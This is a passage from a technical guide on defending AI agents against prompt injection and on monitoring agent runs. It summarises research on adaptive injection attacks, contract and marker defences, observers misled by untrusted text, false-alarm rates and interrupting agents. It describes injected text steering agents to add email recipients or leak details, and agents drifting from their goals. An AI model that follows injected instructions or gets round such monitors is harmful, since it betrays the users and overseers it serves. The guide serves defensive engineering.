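Attackers can also revise their text when a defence stops it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the most successful attack against each of seven defences and compared fixed attacks with ones that adapted to the defence. Averaged over two small open models, the success rate was 15.8 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable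 ones.

The seven defences did not include Task Shield or AlignmentCheck, so the study doesn't show how much adaptive attacks would weaken those two. But their low attack success rates come from tests against fixed attacks, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield may be vulnerable to adaptive ones. An operator should treat 2% or 3% as a favourable estimate.

The defence proposed by He and colleagues trains the agent to reason, after each tool result, about whether its next actions follow from the user's task. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.9% against one model and 3.8% against the other, and no kind succeeded more than 10% of the time. The defence requires training the agent's model, which most customers of commercial models can't do.

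*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions against a short forecast of the tools it might need next, instead of against a complete plan. The agent makes this forecast when it chooses an action, before reading the action's result, so an instruction in that result can't influence the forecast, although earlier text can.

*ActGuard* doesn't automatically block an unexpected tool, because the agent may have learned something that justifies it. To find the retrieved passage that prompted the choice, it hides passages one at a time and measures how the probability of choosing that tool changes. It also traces the details of each call, such as an address or account number, back to the text they came from. A second model examines the suspicious passages, and *ActGuard* hides any that this model classifies as malicious before the agent chooses again.

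Without an attack, the forecasts scored 59% to 72% on Wang and colleagues' measure of planning effectiveness, while plans of the whole task scored 10% to 16%. This gap helps explain why defences based on fixed plans can block legitimate work. Wang and colleagues report attack rates comparable to those of the best existing defences, with task success close to that of runs without an attack.

### Protecting the objective and the observer

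An observer that reads the same untrusted text as the agent can itself be misled. Builders can reduce this risk by controlling where the objective is stored and what the observer reads.

Builders should store the objective outside the text that the agent or its tools can change, as Codex does, and let only the user change it. The harness should give the observer that stored copy, not the agent's latest summary of the task. Storing the objective doesn't by itself prevent drift. In both trading studies, some agents drifted even though the system prompt contained the correct goal throughout.

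The observer should also judge actions separately from retrieved content. AlignmentCheck does this by leaving tool results out of the checker's input, though the agent's own reasoning may still repeat parts of them. In the to-do list example, this means the checker can't see the list, so it has to rely on the agent's claim that paying the electricity bill is on it. Code can partly make up for this by confirming that the bill appears in the list and that the amount matches.

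*APEX* (2026) combines both protections. Before the agent reads any outside content, *APEX* turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each detail of an action must come from. The contract stays fixed for the run. Suppose a user asks the agent to email an accountant the bank details of the top-rated supplier in a spreadsheet. The contract would permit one email, to the accountant, containing the details from the highest-rated row. If injected text led the agent to copy in another recipient or add other suppliers' details, *APEX* would block the email.

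The defense in *APEX* also plants unique markers where no legitimate step would pick them up. If one appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task didn't call for. The paper reports attack success rates of zero on five benchmarks, 0.56% on a sixth, and zero under adaptive attacks.

These protections depend on the contract matching what the user meant. If the contract omits a necessary action, *APEX* blocks legitimate work. A contract can also be too permissive. When a user authorises a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who wrote part of the thread may influence what the reply says, even though the user approved the recipient and the action. *APEX* leaves such cases to a separate policy written for the task.

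## Choosing when to check and how to respond to an alarm

After choosing a check, builders still have to decide when to run it and what the harness should do after an alarm. *APEX* checks an email before the agent sends it, while Claude Code's observer runs when the agent ends its turn. A poor choice of timing or response can leave the agent completing fewer tasks than it would with no check.

### When to run the check

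| When the check runs | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | AlignmentCheck | Can catch a loop or a change of goal early | Costs the most and has the most chances to raise a false alarm |
| Every few steps | KodeAgent's observer | Costs less and sees more new evidence each time | A fault can continue until the next check |
| At the end of a turn | Claude Code's /goal | Doesn't interrupt the agent's work | A long turn may already have done damage |
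| Before an irreversible action | *APEX* | Can prevent the damage | Misses faults that don't show in that action |
| At completion | Codex's completion audit | Can test the whole objective | Comes too late to save wasted work |

If a fault is equally likely to begin at any step, a check every ten steps will let it continue for 4.5 more steps on average, even if the check never misses. In that time, a coding agent might only waste a few edits, while an airline agent might cancel the wrong booking. Builders can check at several points, for instance by running lightweight code checks after every step, an observer at the end of each turn, and a stricter check before any payment, deletion or outgoing message.

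*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that is stricter about riskier actions. It scores how far the meaning of each action is from the agent's current instructions. It flags a destructive action at 0.35 and one that only gathers information at 0.55, so a score of 0.4 would flag deleting a record but not reading one. However, AgentTether makes this comparison after the tool has run, so it can correct the agent's next step but can't prevent the deletion.

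*StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor to judge each action before the agent carries it out. People can annotate a dangerous step with the reason to stop it, but there is nothing to annotate in a safe step, so the monitor may learn when to interrupt without learning when to leave the agent alone. *StepSafe* therefore turns the monitor's false alarms into rules about when to let an action proceed.

People also disagree about when to interrupt an agent. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three people mark where they would have interrupted a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. Given the same written instructions, they marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and their overall agreement was barely better than chance. This was a single run, but it is a reason not to tune a monitor to one person's opinion of when to interrupt.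 A better test is whether interruptions improve the final result.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a check wrongly raises an alarm 2% of the time when it examines a sound run. If it runs 30 times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The check would interrupt about 45% of sound runs. If it ran only three times, it would interrupt about 6%.

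Real checks aren't independent, because each one reads much of the same record as the one before. An odd error message at step 8 is still there at step 9, and an observer that found it suspicious once will probably do so again. If each of 30 checks has a 2% false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 2%, if the same runs set off every check, to 60%, if no run has more than one false alarm. The rate per check is therefore a poor guide to how many runs the check will interrupt, and builders have to measure that on complete runs.

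Modgil's own triggers overlapped almost completely. They relied on a score, intended to represent the agent's frustration, that rose when the agent ran into difficulty. In all five runs tested, the score crossed its threshold between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it to the end, so the triggers fired on 39% to 83% of all actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents' failure to recover, but later published a correction saying that the software had no way to lower the score. A running total needs some way to fall, such as the allowance that Dubey's monitor subtracts at every step.

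Builders can also limit false alarms directly over a whole run instead of at each check, using either Dubey's threshold or the betting rule of Chen and colleagues.

### When failures are rare

Even when the false-alarm rate is fixed for whole runs, most alarms can be false if few runs fail. For example, a check that detects 60% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of sound runs will, on average, raise more false alarms than true ones if fewer than one in seven runs fail.

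If 20% of 1,000 runs fail, the check detects 120 of the 200 failures and raises 80 false alarms on the 800 sound runs, so 120 of its 200 alarms are correct. If only 5% fail, it detects 30 of the 50 failures and raises 95 false alarms on the 950 sound runs. Only 30 of its 125 alarms are then correct, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same.

Improving the agent can therefore make an unchanged check less useful. Whether that matters depends on the response to an alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the 95 false alarms take a little over three hours. If each alarm stops the run, the check prevents 30 bad results but also discards 95 good ones.

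### Continuing with advice

The mildest response is to let the run continue and give the agent advice. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that examines each action together with the agent's five most recent steps. If the environment can't execute the action, Sentry has the agent rewrite it in the correct format. If the agent is looping, stalled or making unsupported claims, Sentry adds a diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries to the agent's instructions. It then reads the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if it judges the agent has recovered.

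Ji and colleagues measured the effect of this advice by continuing the run twice from each of 200 points where Sentry had intervened, once with the advice and once without. The agent got past the immediate problem 60.5% of the time with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 pairs of runs, the same in 101 and lower in 25.

Sentry also improved the average results on all four benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it raised the average reward from 0.170 to 0.468. When Ji and colleagues removed the step that decides whether the agent needs help, the reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent without Sentry. On AppWorld, Sentry raised the share of tests passed from 25.6% to 38.5%, but without that step the share fell to 23.7%.

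Unnecessary advice can do harm, as one of the WebShop runs shows. An older system, AgentGuard, used a fixed rule that warned the agent when its actions left the page unchanged. In one task, the warning helped the agent escape a search loop. In another, the rule triggered a warning after the agent had correctly selected a product's options, because selecting them also left the page unchanged. The agent then left the page, lost the selections and bought the product without them.

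The main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, both as the agent and inside Sentry. In these experiments, Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone. Sentry also outperformed the other intervention systems with a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, but Ji and colleagues did not test a leading commercial model.

### Rolling back and rerunning

Advice leaves the mistake in the agent's context, where it may keep influencing the run. A harness can instead restore the conversation to an earlier step and let the agent continue from there. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey did this with 55 failed runs that written checks had flagged. The harness returned each run to the last step where the agent gathered facts, then tried several kinds of instruction.

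| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The details of the error, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The first row is the control, because a language model can succeed on a second attempt by luck. Naming the failed check recovered 45%, the only improvement that remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent more information didn't help further, even though the detailed message contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs.

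Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It recovered 25 failures and spoiled no correct runs, because the written checks hadn't flagged any of them. Dubey's learned monitor did flag some correct runs, so using it to trigger repairs would have risked spoiling them. The run counts match those of the set Dubey studied when writing the checks. If the runs are the same, the gain may look slightly too large.

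A rollback also can't undo every action the agent has taken. Dubey's agents gathered facts and calculated totals, so rerunning a few steps did no harm. But if an airline agent has already sent a refund, deleting that step from the conversation doesn't bring the money back, and the agent may send it again. The harness has to restore the booking system as well, or give the agent an accurate list of the actions that are still in effect.

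After a failed run, AgentTether looks for the decision that caused the failure, writes guidance for the agent and reruns the whole task. It can remind the agent of that guidance during the rerun. Zhao and colleagues applied it to 123 failed customer-service runs by Qwen3.7-max, allowing up to three more attempts at each task.

| Response to a failed run | Tasks repaired, out of 123 |
|---|---|
| Retry with no information | 53 |
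| Report the benchmark's assessment to the agent | 48 |
| Have the agent reflect on its failure | 55 |
| Diagnose the failure before the rerun | 74 |
| Diagnose it and remind the agent during the rerun | 85 |

The agent repaired only two more tasks using its own reflection than it did by retrying blindly. One reason may be that the cause often comes well before the visible failure. In the banking tasks, the first error came a median of four required steps before the end. In one example, the agent left out the amount when depositing a cheque, so the deposit failed and it couldn't close the account. When it tried to fix the problem, it blamed the account information and repeated the faulty call.

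Reminders helped because the agent gradually stopped following the initial guidance. After five tool calls, 71% of reruns still followed all of it, but by the thirteenth call fewer than half did. In the banking tasks, reminders repaired 13 tasks that the initial guidance alone had not, but lost 3 that it had repaired. The 13 repaired tasks received an average of 11 reminders each, and the 3 lost tasks received 29. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings around a required action can make the agent plan again instead of carrying it out. In the airline tasks, reminders repaired 2 additional tasks and lost 2.

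AgentTether's results assume perfect detection. The benchmark confirmed that each first run had failed and ended the reruns once one succeeded. An airline using the system on live requests would need a runtime check to decide when to rerun a task and when to stop. Any failures the check missed would go unrepaired, and the system might rerun tasks that the agent had already completed.

### Changing the model or stopping

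Switching to a stronger model may rescue some runs that are likely to fail, but not all of them. For example, two runs on airline tasks could each have an 80% chance of failing. In the first, the agent has misunderstood a fare rule that a stronger model could interpret correctly. In the second, the agent has already cancelled a ticket that nobody can restore, so switching models wouldn't help.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, write the advantage of a response *i* as

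τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h),

where *h* is the run so far and *Q* is the expected value of the result after subtracting costs. A probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues. The harness also needs to know how much each alternative would be worth, including the option of quitting.

Zhang and colleagues estimated these values in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed each recorded run to a chosen point and, from there, separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed all along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Calibrating the risk estimates better wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change their order.

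They then tested handovers from small open models to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks.

| When the harness handed over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When the risk of failure was high | 48% | 37% |
| When the expected value of a handover was high | 35% | 45% |
| On every task | 100% | 40% |

The better controller may have led partly because it made wiser decisions about quitting. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate that effect from the effect of its choice of handovers. They scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, minus small penalties for handovers and steps. On that scale, the controller averaged only 0.03 more than quitting every task immediately would. The gains were also small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the available response was to have the same model verify its answer. Training the controller requires an environment that builders can replay,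 such as a simulated booking system.

Stopping makes sense when no other response is likely to work. In a separate test by Dubey of 25 runs with induced failures, a retry fixed four of five cases of goal drift but couldn't fix a broken tool, because it fetched the same broken result again. A simple loop detector ended the five looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30, which saved time but didn't complete the task.

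### Handing over to a person

Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a second agent that watches for three reasons to hand a task to a person:

- **Repetition.** The agent calls the same tool with the same details more than a set number of times, such as three.
- **Complexity.** The task needs fine judgement, involves several systems or carries high stakes.
- **Duration.** The task or a single tool call takes unusually long.

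The complexity trigger can act before the agent makes any mistake. The other two detect symptoms that a few lines of code can measure.

When a trigger fires, the person receives the original request, the full conversation, any partial results, the current state of the task, and a summary of what the agent was trying to do and which trigger fired. In the airline example, an employee might read that the refund tool had returned the same error three times and that no money had moved. The harness should take those facts from its own log, not from the agent's account.

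Xu reports a success rate of 83.6% with the second agent and 75.8% without it, but this is very weak evidence that handovers help. The system handed over only 3 of 517 runs, and only one of those succeeded, so handovers can't account for most of the difference. The average monitored run also lasted about 0.12 milliseconds, far too short for a call to a language model. The triggers are reasonable ideas for a builder to test, but the experiment doesn't show how well they work.

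### When an accurate alarm lowers success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure during a run, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. They then let it interrupt three agents, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning, with and without calibrated probabilities. The table compares each agent alone with the best of these four arrangements. HotPotQA is a set of questions whose answers combine several facts.

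| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, best with interruptions | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, best with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA, even under the best arrangement. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded right away. After a single rollback, an agent often abandoned a correct answer and started unnecessary searches, which triggered more interruptions.

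Better prediction wouldn't have helped much. On HotPotQA, the Qwen agent succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the predictor interrupted it at the usual threshold, and 49% when it was interrupted just as often but at random moments. Allowing interruptions only after step 5 gave 53%. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would have added 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11, though a real system would need a reliable way to pick.

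They summarise the balance in a formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Interruptions help only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *p* is the share of runs that fail without interruptions, *r* is the share of those failures that the system turns into successes, and *d* is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

For the check in the earlier example, suppose the response repairs 45% of the failures the check detects, as in Dubey's best result, and spoils 30% of the sound runs it interrupts. The 30% is an assumption. The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs.

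| Runs that fail | Failures detected | Failures repaired | Sound runs interrupted | Sound runs spoiled | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 54 | 80 | 24 | +3 points |
| 10% | 60 | 27 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| 5% | 30 | 13.5 | 95 | 28.5 | −1.5 points |

In the formula, r is 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and d is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so the break-even failure rate is 0.03 / 0.30, or 10%. If a gentler response spoiled only 10% of the sound runs it interrupted, the same check would help whenever more than about 3.6% of runs failed.

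The results on ALFWorld fit this reasoning. The agents failed so often that there were few successes to disrupt, and Qwen's improvement of 2.8 points was statistically clear. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) also reports benefits from interrupting an agent when a monitor predicts that it will break a rule within the next three steps. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the responses tested reduced rule-breaking. But the best response differed between combinations, and an agent that breaks fewer rules doesn't necessarily complete more tasks.

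### Testing a check on its own deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing a system on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interruptions, before turning it on. Their 50-task trial on ALFWorld gave a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. Because 89% of the runs failed, they predicted a small gain, and the full test confirmed their prediction.

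A trial this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. With a success rate of 11%, the agent completed only five or six of the 50 tasks in each pass, too few to estimate disruption precisely. Agents' results also vary between attempts, so some tasks will change from success to failure without any interruption. Running the agent twice without interruptions would show how much of the apparent disruption and recovery is ordinary variation.

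A fuller procedure would also test the check separately from the response:

1. **Establish the ground truth.** Decide how to measure success, for example from the final state of a test booking system. Where no such measurement exists, have people judge the runs without seeing the alarms.
2. **Hold out some tasks.** Write the check and set its threshold on one group of tasks, then freeze both and measure the error rates on another. Keep all attempts at the same task in the same group.
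3. **Induce failures at known steps.** Break a tool, return the wrong document or make the refund call fail without an error message. Record how often the check raises an alarm and how many steps it takes. Report natural failures separately, since Dubey's monitor did much worse on them.
4. **Make harmless changes.** Reword the tool messages, reorder the search results or have the customers write in a different style. Any alarm on a run that still succeeds is a false alarm.
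5. **Record alarms without acting on them.** Let every run finish so that its true outcome is known, and count at most one false alarm per run.
6. **Test the response.** When an alarm goes off, choose at random whether to respond or let the run continue, and compare the results for runs that would have failed with those for runs that would have succeeded. In a simulation, the harness can copy the run and try both. Include a plain retry and a simple step limit for comparison.
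7. **Put an interval around each rate.** If the check detects 18 of 30 failures, its detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%. With 120 of 200, it narrows to between 53% and 67%. Even a check with no false alarms in 300 sound runs could have a true rate of 1.2%. These intervals assume unrelated runs, so if the test repeats tasks, calculate them by resampling whole tasks.

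The builder can then put the unfavourable ends of the intervals into the formula. In the example with 20% failures, a detection rate of 41% instead of 60% would still give a gain of about 1.3 points. In the example with 10% failures, which broke even at 60%, the lower rate would give a loss of about 0.9 points, so it would be better to send the alarms to a reviewer than to let them interrupt the agent.
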